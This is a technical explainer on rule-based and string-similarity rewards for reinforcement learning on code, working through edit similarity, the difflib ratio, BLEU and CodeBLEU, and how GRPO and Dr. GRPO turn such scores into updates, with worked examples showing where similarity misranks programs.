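# Rule-based and string-similarity rewards in reinforcement learning for code

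## Training code models with rewards computed by rules

A language model that writes code gets most of its ability from pre-training, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) across a large body of text and source code. Developers then train it further on the tasks they care about, usually in one of two ways. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they train the model to reproduce correct answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a number (the reward), and the training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

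A rule-based reward is a score that a fixed program computes, without a human rater or a trained scoring model. For code, the obvious choice is a program that runs the model's output against tests. Other programs need much less computation, and the best known of these measures how closely the text of the output matches a known good solution. This score can be computed even when the code is hard to run, but it can be high for a wrong program that resembles the known solution and low for a correct program written differently.

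### Imitation and reinforcement on one small task

In *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) trained models on about 2,000 tasks that involved updating old code for a new version of a library. Version 2.0 of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work, removed `np.product`, a function that multiplies together all the numbers in a list. Programmers now use `np.prod` instead. Suppose the model receives the old line, `return np.product(xs)`, with a note about the change, and has to rewrite it. The reference solution, or known answer, is `return np.prod(xs)`.

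The model writes its answer one token at a time, and each token has a probability that depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. The probability of a whole output *c* given a prompt *p* is the product of these:

$$\pi_\theta(c \mid p) = \prod_{i=1}^{L} p_\theta(c_i \mid p, c_{<i})$$

Here θ stands for the model's weights and *L* for the number of tokens. Researchers call this probability distribution over outputs the policy.

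Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises the probability of each token in the reference solution, given the prompt and the tokens before it. For example, it makes `prod` more probable after the prompt and `return np.`. SFT gives no credit for a different but equally correct answer, and somebody has to supply the target text. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025) note in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* that it is hard to get enough good demonstrations.

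Reinforcement learning begins with sampling. The policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, each of which is a rollout. One rollout might contain `np.prod(xs)`, another might leave the old line as it was, and a third might use `np.multiply.reduce(xs)`, which gives the same result for a list by another route. A reward function *r* scores each one, and training tries to raise the average score. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992 that later methods build on, does this by moving the weights in the direction

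$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[(r(c) - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid p)\big]$$

where *b* is a baseline, roughly the score one would expect for that prompt. If a rollout beats the baseline, the update makes all of its tokens more likely. If it falls short, the update makes them less likely.

The model receives the reward only as a number, which does not identify the wrong token. Only the scoring program has access to the reference solution, if there is one. The method also depends on what the policy already produces, because there is no success to reinforce if no rollout contains `np.prod` or another working call.

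### Five kinds of reward, roughly in order of cost

In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) trained four code models of 7 to 8 billion parameters with five different rewards.

The rule-based reward that takes the least computation is a format reward, which checks that the output has the expected layout, regardless of what the code says. Ouyang and colleagues give a reward of 1 if their program can extract any code from the output and 0 otherwise. Wu and colleagues give +1 if the model puts its reasoning and its answer in separate marked sections and −1 if it does not.

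A syntax reward checks whether a parser can turn the code into a syntax tree, the structure of statements and expressions that a computer needs before it can run the code. In Python, this takes one function call. The check catches a missing bracket, but code that parses but returns the wrong number still gets the full reward.

Static checking can catch some crashes without running the program. Ouyang and colleagues use Pylint, which looks for undefined names, unreachable code, unused imports and poor style, and take its score out of ten, divided by ten, as a reward. Pylint isn't given the task, so a tidy solution to a different problem also scores well.

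A similarity reward compares the output with the reference solution by characters, tokens or the shape of the syntax tree. Of the four rewards that avoid running the code, only this one carries information about the particular task, but it does not distinguish differences that matter from those that don't.

An execution reward runs the code against tests in an isolated environment. Ouyang and colleagues use the share of tests passed as the reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which describes a family of general-purpose reasoning models, uses a stricter reward for contest problems, giving 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. Execution rewards are the only kind that measure the code's behaviour, but they are limited to the behaviour that the tests check.

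The table applies four of these to five possible rewrites of the NumPy line, all of which pass a format check. Static checking here only searches for undefined names, in a file that imports NumPy as `np`. Similarity is one minus the ratio of the number of single-character edits to the length of the longer line.

| Model's line | Syntax | Static check | Similarity | Tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return np.prod(xs)` | valid | clean | 1.00 | pass |
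| `return np.multiply.reduce(xs)` | valid | clean | 0.59 | pass |
| `return np.product(xs)` | valid | clean | 0.86 | fail |
| `return numpy.prod(xs)` | valid | undefined name | 0.86 | fail |
| `return np.prod(xs` | invalid | not run | 0.94 | fail |

The correct alternative has the lowest similarity, and the line that does not parse ranks second. Using a single short line exaggerates the problem, and a syntax check before the comparison would reject the unparseable line. How often similarity misranks realistic programs has to be measured.

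Tests can also reject correct solutions and accept inadequate ones. One task in SWE-bench Verified asks for a change to a diagram tool that comes with Pylint. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the tests for that task import a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four active maintainers of three open-source projects to review patches that had passed the automated tests, and found that many were not fit to merge.

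Ouyang and colleagues measured total training time and found that static checking and similarity rewards took about as long as format and syntax checks. Execution rewards took 2.06 times as long as those checks for one conventional model and 1.93 times as long for the other. For two diffusion models, which refine a whole program repeatedly instead of writing it from left to right, the type of reward made almost no difference to training time. The problems were short and self-contained, which is close to the easiest case for running tests.

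### Why anyone scores code without running it

For most real software, the tests are missing or will not run, which is a better reason to give them up than a doubling of training time. Testing a change to an existing project requires the right version of the repository, compatible versions of every dependency, and tests that cover the change. Researchers usually package all this in a Docker container, an isolated copy of the software environment, and someone has to build one for each task. In *SWE-RL*, Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) observe that earlier reinforcement learning with execution feedback had been limited to competitive programming, where each solution is a single self-contained program.

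Their alternative was to use the public history of the code-hosting site GitHub. A pull request is a proposed change to a project, and if the project's maintainers accept and merge it, its patch can serve as a reference solution. Wei and colleagues cloned 4.6 million repositories, assembled 24 million pull requests and kept about 11 million after filtering. *Nemotron-Cascade* reports that the burden of running Docker containers had limited earlier test-based work to about 10,000 distinct tasks. It too scores software patches without running them, partly by using another language model's judgement.

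Comparing 11 million with 10,000 somewhat overstates the advantage of similarity rewards. For the reinforcement learning itself, Wei and colleagues selected only pull requests that met further conditions, such as a linked issue describing a bug. They trained for 1,600 steps with 32 problems in each, or 51,200 problems at most. That is still about five times the test-based figure, but far less than a thousand times.

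Test-based training is still laborious in 2026. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes runs of six to eight days on 4,578 tasks, in which a single training step may need 512 environments at once (64 tasks with 8 rollouts each). *SWE-World* (2026) describes the dependence on Docker as resource-intensive and brittle, because constantly creating containers uses up memory and storage and often destabilises training. *SWE-World* proposes a replacement for Docker, so it is not a neutral source, but the figures from the first paper suggest that the difficulty is real.

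Better engineering can reduce some of the time spent checking programs. On contest problems, *Nemotron-Cascade* cut the time for checking a batch of 1,024 programs from 1,172 to 416 seconds by running the checks alongside other work. For coding agents, which explore a repository and run commands over many turns, scoring takes a small part of the total time. *Dockerless* (2026) compared three ways of scoring agents, including test execution. Producing a rollout took 2,308 seconds on average, and scoring it added between 41 and 180 seconds. A faster reward therefore saves little time for these agents, and they still need an environment in which to run commands. Wei and colleagues avoided needing one by putting the full text of the relevant files in the prompt and having the model reply with a set of edits.

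Similarity rewards have two other arguments in their favor besides saving computation. Ouyang and colleagues point out that test results are sparse. Early in training, many programs score zero, including some that are nearly right, whereas a similarity score still separates the near misses from the rest. Wu and colleagues also argue that the pass rate is the wrong target for their task, because they want to train models to migrate code to a new library version, not to write correct code in general. This argument has some force where the old function still works, since code that still calls it would pass the tests. It has less force where the library has removed the function, and Wu and colleagues themselves use tests to judge the trained models.

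### Text overlap before 2025, and the effect of DeepSeek-R1

*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) surveys more than 50 papers from 2018 to 2025. According to the survey, text overlap was first used as a reward for describing code. A 2018 system that summarized programs was rewarded using BLEU, a machine-translation score that counts the word sequences an output shares with a reference. For writing code, CodeRL (2022) used test results. PPO-Coder (2023) kept the tests and added similarity of syntax trees and of data flow (how values pass from one variable to another), because test results alone gave too little feedback. Other researchers used similarity where there was nothing to run. IRCoCo (2024) completed unfinished code and used BLEU and edit similarity, which falls as more character edits separate the output from the reference. SecRepair (2024) repaired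 security flaws and used CodeBLEU, a variant of BLEU that also compares code structure, and a learned measure of similar meaning.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards. For mathematics, the rule did little more than check that the final answer matched the known one. Wei and colleagues present their work, published the following month, as an extension of this method to real software projects. Wu and colleagues followed in June with work on library updates. Both groups used graded similarity rewards because a bug usually has many acceptable fixes, whereas a typical maths problem has one final answer to match.

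Masud and colleagues advise against relying on similarity where tests are available. They recommend keeping execution as the main reward, using similarity to supplement the reward where tests are sparse, and never treating a high similarity score as evidence of correctness. This is their judgement from reading the literature, and they ran no experiments.

### Pass@k and the benchmarks

Whatever reward they train with, researchers almost always evaluate the finished model by running its code. The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled programs passes all the tests for a problem. The usual way to estimate it is to sample *n* programs, count the number *c* that pass, and compute

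$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the problems. If 3 of 10 samples pass, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is about 0.92. Pass@1 thus measures how reliable a single attempt is, and larger values of *k* come closer to measuring whether the model can solve the problem at all. Some researchers, Ouyang and colleagues among them, instead take one output per problem with the randomness switched off and report the share that pass, also under the name pass@1.

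Four benchmarks matter most for the evidence on rule-based rewards.

- HumanEval+ has 164 short Python problems and adds tests for unusual inputs to those of the older HumanEval. It serves as a check on general coding ability. One problem is worth 0.6 percentage points, so a difference of a point or two rests on very few programs.
- CodeUpdateArena has 670 tasks that require a changed library function, with updates to 54 functions in seven Python packages. A language model helped to invent the updates, so a model under test cannot have met them in its pre-training data. Each task has at least three tests.
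- LiveCodeBench collects recent problems from programming contests, and evaluators can restrict it to problems that appeared after a model's training data ends. In *Nemotron-Cascade*, the subset from August 2024 to May 2025 has 454 problems.
- SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The model must change the project so that tests which failed before now pass, without breaking those that passed already.

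SWE-bench Verified was the main benchmark for software engineering in 2025 but is no longer a useful measure. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. Experienced engineers had audited 138 of its tasks, chosen because OpenAI's o3 model did not solve them consistently, and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could also reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks, a sign that it had seen them in training. By September 2026, Epoch AI had labeled the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a successor, but its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken.

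SWE-bench Verified scores from 2025 are therefore of little use for comparing a model with today's. Comparing one model before and after a given kind of training is safer, since both versions have the same pre-training and are scored on the same faulty tests.

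## How string similarity between two programs is computed

Suppose a model has to complete a function that adds two numbers, and the reference solution is `return a + b`. The model might write `return a - b`, which is wrong, or `return b + a` or `return sum((a, b))`, which are both correct. Text-similarity measures differ in how close they rate each answer to the reference, but the two that researchers have used most for recent training both rate the wrong answer closest.

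### Exact match

The simplest measure has only two values:

$$\text{EM}(x, y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } N(x) = N(y) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here *x* is the model's output, *y* is the reference, and *N* is a normalization step that removes differences the designer considers irrelevant. All three answers above score 0. `return a+b`, without the spaces, scores 1 if *N* removes spaces around operators and 0 if it doesn't.

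Each designer chooses a different *N*. Wu and colleagues normalize return values before they compare. They considered Critical Diff Check, a variant that adds rules to exact match, but rejected it because it handles only renamed functions, while their data also includes new parameters and changed behavior.

Two patches can count as an "exact match" even when their texts differ. SWE-bench (2025), the project behind SWE-bench Verified, published a script that looks for benchmark submissions that reproduce the human-written reference fix. The script normalizes each file's changes, then checks that the submission edits every file the reference edits and contains every block of changes in the reference. A submission that contains the whole reference fix and some unrelated edits still counts as a match.

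### Edit similarity

Edit similarity gives partial credit. It starts from the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. A program finds this distance by filling in a table. If *D*(*i*, *j*) is the distance between the first *i* characters of *x* and the first *j* characters of *y*, then

$$D(i,j) = \min \begin{cases} D(i-1,\,j) + 1 \\ D(i,\,j-1) + 1 \\ D(i-1,\,j-1) + [x_i \neq y_j] \end{cases}$$

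The bracket is 1 if the two characters differ and 0 if they are the same. The first row and column of the table hold the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on, because turning an empty string into *j* characters takes *j* insertions. The last cell holds the distance between the full strings. Dividing it by the longer length and subtracting the result from 1 gives the similarity used in the earlier NumPy table:

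$$\text{ES}(x,y) = 1 - \frac{D(|x|,|y|)}{\max(|x|,|y|)}$$

The reference `return a + b` has 12 characters. Changing the plus sign to a minus sign takes one substitution, so `return a - b` has a similarity of 11/12, or 0.917. Swapping the operands takes two substitutions, so `return b + a` scores 10/12, or 0.833.

The third answer has 18 characters. Changing `a + b` to `sum((a, b))` takes nine edits: inserting five characters before the `a`, deleting the space after it, replacing the plus sign with a comma and adding two closing brackets. The similarity is therefore 9/18, or 0.5.

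Wu and colleagues describe edit similarity in words, as a comparison based on the edits needed to turn the output into the target. The figures below for their reward use the formula above.

### The difflib ratio

Python's standard library includes a module for comparing sequences, difflib, whose `SequenceMatcher` class computes a different score. According to the documentation for Python's *difflib*, the ratio is

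$$\text{ratio}(x,y) = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where *T* is the total number of characters in both strings and *M* is the number that match. To find *M*, the program looks for the longest block of consecutive characters that occurs in both strings. It then repeats the search in the text to the left of that block and in the text to the right, and continues until nothing matches.

The longest block that `return sum((a, b))` shares with the reference is `return` and the space after it (7 characters). To the right of that block, both strings contain a space followed by `b` (2 characters), and between these two blocks both contain an `a` (1 character). So *M* is 10, *T* is 12 + 18 = 30, and the ratio is 20/30, or 0.667. For the other two answers, the ratio equals the edit similarity, at 0.917 and 0.833.

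The two measures differ mainly when the strings have different lengths. If a model outputs the reference followed by an equal number of unrelated characters, the edit similarity is 0.5 and the difflib ratio is 0.667. The difflib ratio therefore gives a smaller penalty for padding and for correct solutions that are longer than the reference.

The search always takes the longest matching block first, so it may not find the largest possible *M*, and the result can depend on which string comes first. The documentation gives the example of "tide" and "diet", which share no block longer than one letter. When several blocks tie, the search takes the one that starts earliest in the first string. With "tide" first, it matches the *t*. Nothing comes before the *t* in "tide" or after it in "diet", so the search ends with a ratio of 0.25. With "diet" first, it matches the *d* and then the *e*, and the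 ratio is 0.5. I expect the effect to be smaller for longer programs, which usually share long blocks that anchor the comparison, but keeping the same argument order avoids it when reproducing a published reward.

### BLEU, CodeBLEU and syntax trees

BLEU compares tokens instead of characters. For each length *n* from 1 to 4, it takes every run of *n* consecutive tokens in the output and computes the share *pₙ* that also occur in the reference. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP that lowers the score of outputs shorter than the reference:

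$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \cdot \exp\Big(\tfrac{1}{4}\sum_{n=1}^{4} \log p_n\Big)$$

The measure works badly on single lines. None of the three answers shares a run of three tokens with the reference `return a + b`. A geometric mean is zero if any share is zero, so all three answers score 0 unless the implementation adds a smoothing term. If the calculation uses only single tokens and pairs, the wrong `return a - b` scores 0.5, because three of its four tokens and one of its three pairs match. The correct `return b + a` still scores 0, because all its tokens match but none of its pairs do.

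CodeBLEU is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU} = \alpha\,\text{BLEU} + \beta\,\text{BLEU}_{w} + \gamma\,\text{Match}_{ast} + \delta\,\text{Match}_{df}$$

The default weights are 0.25 each. BLEU*w* is BLEU with more weight on language keywords such as `return` than on other tokens. Match*ast* is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also occur in the output, ignoring variable names. Match*df* is the share of the reference's data-flow links that the output reproduces, where a link records that one variable's value comes from another variable.

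The syntax part ignores variable names, so the correct answer `return b + a` has the same tree as `return a + b` and gets full marks on this part. Whether this part also detects the wrong operator in `return a - b` depends on the parser. Python's own parser gives addition and subtraction different nodes, but a parser that records only "binary operation on two names" produces the same tree for both. Data flow doesn't detect the error, since `a - b` uses the same two variables as `a + b`.

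Another option is to count the fewest nodes that must be inserted, deleted or relabeled to turn one program's tree into the other's. In Python's own tree, with variable names kept, the wrong `return a - b` is one relabeling away from the reference and the correct `return b + a` is two away, so the wrong program still scores as more similar, as it does when counting character edits. Song, Lothritz and colleagues tested this kind of distance in several programming languages and found that it correlates highly with established metrics (*Revisiting Code Similarity Evaluation with Abstract Syntax Tree Edit Distance*). This suggests that switching from text to trees changes the scores less than one might hope.

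### From similarity to reward

SWE-RL, the method of Wei and colleagues, uses the difflib ratio almost unchanged:

$$R = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the format is wrong} \\ \text{ratio}(\text{patch}, \text{reference patch}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The lowest reward for a well-formed answer is 0, so even a useless patch in the right format scores at least one point more than a malformed one. The formula has no separate check that the patched code parses.

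Wu and colleagues do include a syntax check. They adapted the scheme from Logic-RL, an earlier project that trained models on logic puzzles. Their correctness reward, which they call ES*, is

$$\text{ES}^* = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the code is not valid syntax} \\ 3.5 \times \text{ES} - 1.5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Valid code scores between −1.5 and 2. Adding the format reward of +1 or −1 brings the total to between −3 and 3. A version based on exact match, EM*, was also tested. It gives 2 for a match, −1.5 for valid code that doesn't match and −2 for invalid code.

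The table shows the scores for the example and three more lines. Each line is scored as if it were the whole text being compared, and the scores exclude the format reward.

| Model's line | Correct? | Edit similarity | difflib ratio | ES* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a + b` | yes | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.00 |
| `return a - b` | no | 0.917 | 0.917 | 1.71 |
| `return b + a` | yes | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.42 |
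| `return a+b` | yes | 0.833 | 0.909 | 1.42 |
| `return sum((a, b))` | yes | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.25 |
| `pass` | no | 0.083 | 0.125 | −1.21 |
| `return a + b)` | no | 0.923 | 0.960 | −2.00 |

Because of the syntax check, the last row, which has a stray bracket, scores lower than `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. The check does not affect the score of the incorrect line `return a - b`. Under EM*, every valid line in the table except the reference gets −1.5, so the reward cannot distinguish a nearly correct line from `pass`.

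The constants 3.5 and 1.5 matter mainly because they set the weight of similarity relative to the two checks. The difference of 2 between good and bad format counts as much as a difference of 0.57 in edit similarity. Adding a constant to every score has no effect on the update, because GRPO compares each output with others for the same prompt.

### Whole programs, changed lines and patches

The same measure gives very different scores depending on which text it compares. Wu and colleagues compare the code in the answer section of the model's output with the whole target snippet. The comparison excludes the model's reasoning but includes any lines the task leaves unchanged.

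The documentation for their code includes Wu and colleagues' example of a training task. NumPy has deprecated a function for attaching a description to a custom array operation, and the model has to assign the description directly instead. The old code is:

```python
import numpy as np

my_ufunc = np.frompyfunc(lambda x: x**2, 1, 1)

np._add_newdoc_ufunc(my_ufunc, "This is a custom ufunc that squares the input.")
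```

In the target, only the last line is different:

```python
my_ufunc.__doc__ = "This is a custom ufunc that squares the input."
```

If the model copies the old code unchanged, its answer is 25 edits away from the target. The old code has 148 characters, so the edit similarity is 0.83 and ES* is 1.41 out of a possible 2. Comparing only the last lines would give a similarity of 0.69 and a reward of 0.91. That is still high for an answer that doesn't attempt the task, because both lines contain the same 46-character description.

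An answer that attempts the update but writes `my_ufunc.doc`, without the underscores, fails to set the description, yet its whole-snippet similarity is 0.97 and its reward is 1.90. All realistic answers to this task, from an untouched copy to a perfect solution, fall in roughly the top sixth of the reward's range for valid code.

Comparing patches instead of finished code avoids rewarding a model for returning the original code unchanged. Suppose the buggy line is `return a - b` and the fix is `return a + b`. A model that leaves the bug in place scores 0.917 if the reward compares the finished lines, but has no patch to score if the reward compares patches.

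Wei and colleagues have the model write search-and-replace edits, each of which quotes a passage of the existing file and gives its replacement. Their public code includes the function they used in the paper to score these edits, and a second function for patches in the standard "unified diff" format. A third takes the original, reference and predicted contents of each file, so it works with any edit format. In the example included with the code, the task is to add type annotations to the first line of a sorting function. The model's reply contains some reasoning and an edit that produces the reference version of the file, and it scores 1.0. The score depends on the change the edit makes and is not affected by the reasoning.

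Patches also contain shared text, though. A unified diff lists the removed and added lines, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Python's function for producing one includes three unchanged lines on each side by default. The difflib ratios below show the effect on the correct answers in the example.

| Text compared | `return b + a` | `return sum((a, b))` |
|---|---|---|
| New line only | 0.833 | 0.667 |
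| Removed line and new line | 0.926 | 0.833 |
| The same, with 100 characters of context | 0.984 | 0.962 |

The removed line and the context are identical in the model's patch and the reference patch, so they raise both scores towards 1 and shrink the gap between them from 0.17 to 0.02. A similarity of 0.95 can therefore mean a nearly perfect fix or a completely different fix in the right place. Scores from two projects are comparable only if both build their patches the same way.

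Removing the spaces around the plus sign lowers edit similarity as much as swapping the operands does, even though it doesn't change what the program does. One remedy is to parse both programs and print them again in a standard layout before comparing them, which removes differences in spacing but not in variable names or structure.

### The autojunk shortcut

difflib's default `autojunk` setting can distort the ratio for longer texts. If the second string has at least 200 characters, `SequenceMatcher` ignores any character that makes up more than about 1% of that string when searching for matching blocks.

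The module's author, Tim Peters, explained on the Python mailing list that the shortcut was meant for comparing files line by line. One user had C programs with hundreds of lines that contained only a brace or a semicolon, and ignoring such lines cut the comparison time from hours to seconds in the worst cases. In Python-Dev's *Issue 2986*, a discussion of bug reports about the shortcut, Peters says that two uses drove the design: treating a file as a sequence of lines, and treating a line as a sequence of characters. A reward that treats an entire patch as one sequence of characters does not match either use.

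When programs are compared character by character, the shortcut can remove most of the text from the search. In a patch of 1,000 characters, any character that occurs more than about ten times is popular, which normally includes the space and the common letters. A matching block can still contain popular characters, but only if it extends from a rarer one or, when the search finds no rarer match, starts at the beginning of both stretches of text being compared. In an extreme case from the mailing-list discussion, one string is an *x* followed by 199 *y*s, the other is 199 *y*s, and their ratio is 0.9975. Adding one more *y* to the second string should lower the ratio only to about 0.995, but *y* becomes popular because the string now has 200 characters. Since the two strings also begin with different characters, nothing matches and the ratio falls to 0.

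Real code contains enough rare characters that the ratio is unlikely to fall to 0, but it can still be too low. The rule also depends only on the second string. If a reward function puts the model's patch second, two nearly identical patches of 199 and 200 characters can get noticeably different scores. Python's current documentation warns that the default can cause "pathological cases" and advises users to consider turning it off with `autojunk=False`.

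The guide to Wei and colleagues' public code doesn't mention the `autojunk` setting, but it does warn that they reorganized the code before release and that it may differ from the version they used internally. Anyone who reuses a difflib reward should set `autojunk` explicitly and record it along with the argument order and the amount of context in each patch.

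## How GRPO and DAPO turn scores into updates

The training algorithm must compare a score with a baseline before using it to update the weights. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm, estimates the baseline with a second network, typically about as large as the policy. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which removes that network. GRPO samples several outputs for each prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. *DeepSeekMath* used a trained reward model to score the outputs, but GRPO requires only one number per output, so a fixed rule can replace the reward model.

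### From scores to advantages

For each prompt *p*, the policy produces a group of *G* rollouts, *c*₁ to *c_G*. Shao and colleagues used groups of 64, Wei and colleagues 16 and Wu and colleagues 8. The reward function gives each rollout a reward *rᵢ*. GRPO subtracts the group's mean μ and divides by its standard deviation σ:

$$\mu = \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_G}{G}, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{(r_1-\mu)^2 + \dots + (r_G-\mu)^2}{G}}, \qquad \hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

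The result is the rollout's advantage, and its sign determines whether the update makes the rollout more or less likely. Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, including any reasoning tokens before the code.

Suppose four of the answers to the addition task form a group, and the reward is ES*, the edit-similarity reward with a syntax check. The group's mean reward is 0.34, and the standard deviation is 1.46. The table shows the resulting advantages, along with those from a reward of 1 for passing the tests and 0 for failing.

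| Rollout | Correct? | ES* | Advantage from ES* | Test reward | Advantage from tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `return a - b` | no | 1.71 | +0.94 | 0 | −1 |
| `return b + a` | yes | 1.42 | +0.74 | 1 | +1 |
| `return sum((a, b))` | yes | 0.25 | −0.06 | 1 | +1 |
| `return a + b)` | no | −2.00 | −1.61 | 0 | −1 |

Under the similarity reward, the update reinforces the wrong program most strongly and slightly discourages one of the two correct programs. The format reward would not change this, because it adds the same amount to all four programs' scores.

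The update can also push single tokens in the wrong direction. Two of the rollouts begin with `return a`. One continues with a minus sign and has an advantage of +0.94. The other continues with a plus sign, which is the right operator, but then adds a stray bracket and has an advantage of −1.61. The update therefore makes the minus sign more likely after `return a` and the plus sign less likely. The test reward would discourage both signs equally.

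Advantages also depend on the other rollouts in the group. If the fourth rollout were the reference solution, `return a + b`, instead of the syntax error, it would get the highest advantage, +0.99. The wrong program would still get +0.55, and the correct program with `sum` would fall from −0.06 to −1.65 because the syntax error would no longer pull down the mean.

### The probability ratio, the clip and the KL penalty

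GRPO adjusts the weights θ to increase this objective:

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|c_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|c_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat{A}_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big) - \beta D_{i,t}\Big)\right]$$

The expectation 𝔼 is an average over prompts and sampled groups. The term |*cᵢ*| is the number of tokens in rollout *i*, so the formula averages over the tokens of each rollout and then over the rollouts in the group.

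The ratio ρ compares the current probability of a token with its probability when the policy produced the rollout:

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{p_\theta(c_{i,t} \mid p, c_{i,<t})}{p_{\text{old}}(c_{i,t} \mid p, c_{i,<t})}$$

At the first update after sampling, the two probabilities are equal, so the ratio is 1. Apart from the KL penalty and the averaging over tokens, this update is the REINFORCE update with the advantage in place of reward minus baseline. The ratio matters when the algorithm makes several updates from the same rollouts, because the later updates use samples from a slightly outdated policy.

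The clip limits how far those updates can go. With the common setting ε = 0.2, a token with a positive advantage stops contributing once its probability has risen by 20%, and a token with a negative advantage stops once its probability has fallen by 20%. If the minus sign had a probability of 0.30 when the policy produced the group, the group can raise it to about 0.36. The minimum in the formula keeps the clip one-sided, so if a token with a negative advantage has become more likely, for example because of updates from other prompts, the full correction still applies.

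Shao et al. and Wei et al. make only one update per batch of rollouts, so the ratio is always 1 when they compute the gradient and the clip has no effect.

The last term is the KL penalty, which discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. For each token, GRPO estimates the drift as

$$D_{i,t} = x - \log x - 1, \qquad x = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(c_{i,t} \mid p, c_{i,<t})}{p_\theta(c_{i,t} \mid p, c_{i,<t})}$$

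This term is zero if the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. The coefficient β sets its weight. Shao and colleagues used 0.04, and Wu and colleagues used 0.001.

Differentiating the formula shows that the second setting, β = 0.001, does little to restrain ordinary changes in the policy. If a token's probability has doubled since the start of training, the penalty pulls its log-probability back with a strength of β/2, or 0.0005. An advantage of 0.94 pushes almost 1,900 times harder. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the advantages in a group partly cancel, while the penalty on a given token keeps pulling the same way. The penalty also grows quickly for tokens whose probability has fallen close to zero.

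### What dividing by the standard deviation does

Dividing by σ removes the scale of the reward. Suppose every reward in a group is a linear function of similarity *s*, so that *r* = *as* + *b* with *a* positive. The mean is then *a* times the mean similarity plus *b*, and the standard deviation is *a* times the standard deviation of the similarities. Both constants cancel:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{(a s_i + b) - (a\mu_s + b)}{a\,\sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \mu_s}{\sigma_s}$$

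If every program in a group is valid and well-formatted, the constants 3.5 and 1.5 in ES* therefore have no effect, and raw edit similarity would give the same update.

Dividing by the standard deviation also makes small differences count as much as large ones. Similarities of 0.90, 0.91, 0.92 and 0.93 give advantages of −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, and so do similarities of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 1.00. In an answer of 100 characters, a difference of 0.01 is a single edit, so a few spaces can produce as large an update as the difference between a similarity of 0.10 and an exact match.

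Comparing answers within a group can also correct for a score that is too generous. In the NumPy task where the model has to attach a description to an array operation, returning the old code unchanged earns 1.41 out of 2. If the group also contains two perfect answers and one that writes `my_ufunc.doc` without the underscores, the unchanged copy gets an advantage of −1.71, so the update strongly discourages it despite its high score. The perfect answers get +0.71 each. The answer without the underscores doesn't work, but it gets +0.30 because it is closer to the reference than the group's average.

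### Dr. GRPO

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that GRPO biases the training by dividing by σ and by each rollout's length. The paper's variant, Dr. GRPO (for "GRPO done right"), uses *rᵢ* − μ as the advantage and divides by a constant instead of the rollout's length.

They object to dividing by σ because it changes the relative weight of prompts. With a right-or-wrong reward and one success in eight rollouts, GRPO gives the success an advantage of +2.65 and each failure −0.38. With four successes, the advantages are +1 and −1. Without the division, they would be +0.875 and −0.125 in the first case and ±0.5 in the second. GRPO therefore increases the relative weight of prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails.

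*What Broke & Why*, a 2026 guide to this kind of training, goes further and describes the nearly decided prompts as the ones with the most influence (*What Broke & Why* (2026)). That is true of the individual advantages but misleading about the update as a whole. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, prove that for right-or-wrong rewards and a single update per batch, leaving aside length averaging and the KL penalty, GRPO's update for a prompt is

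$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where *s̄*₊ and *s̄*₋ are the average gradients of the log-probability for the correct and incorrect rollouts. Dr. GRPO has σ² in place of σ. Since σ is 0.33 for one success in eight and 0.50 for four, the evenly split group gets the larger multiplier under both algorithms. The nearly decided group gets 66% as much under GRPO and 44% as much under Dr. GRPO.

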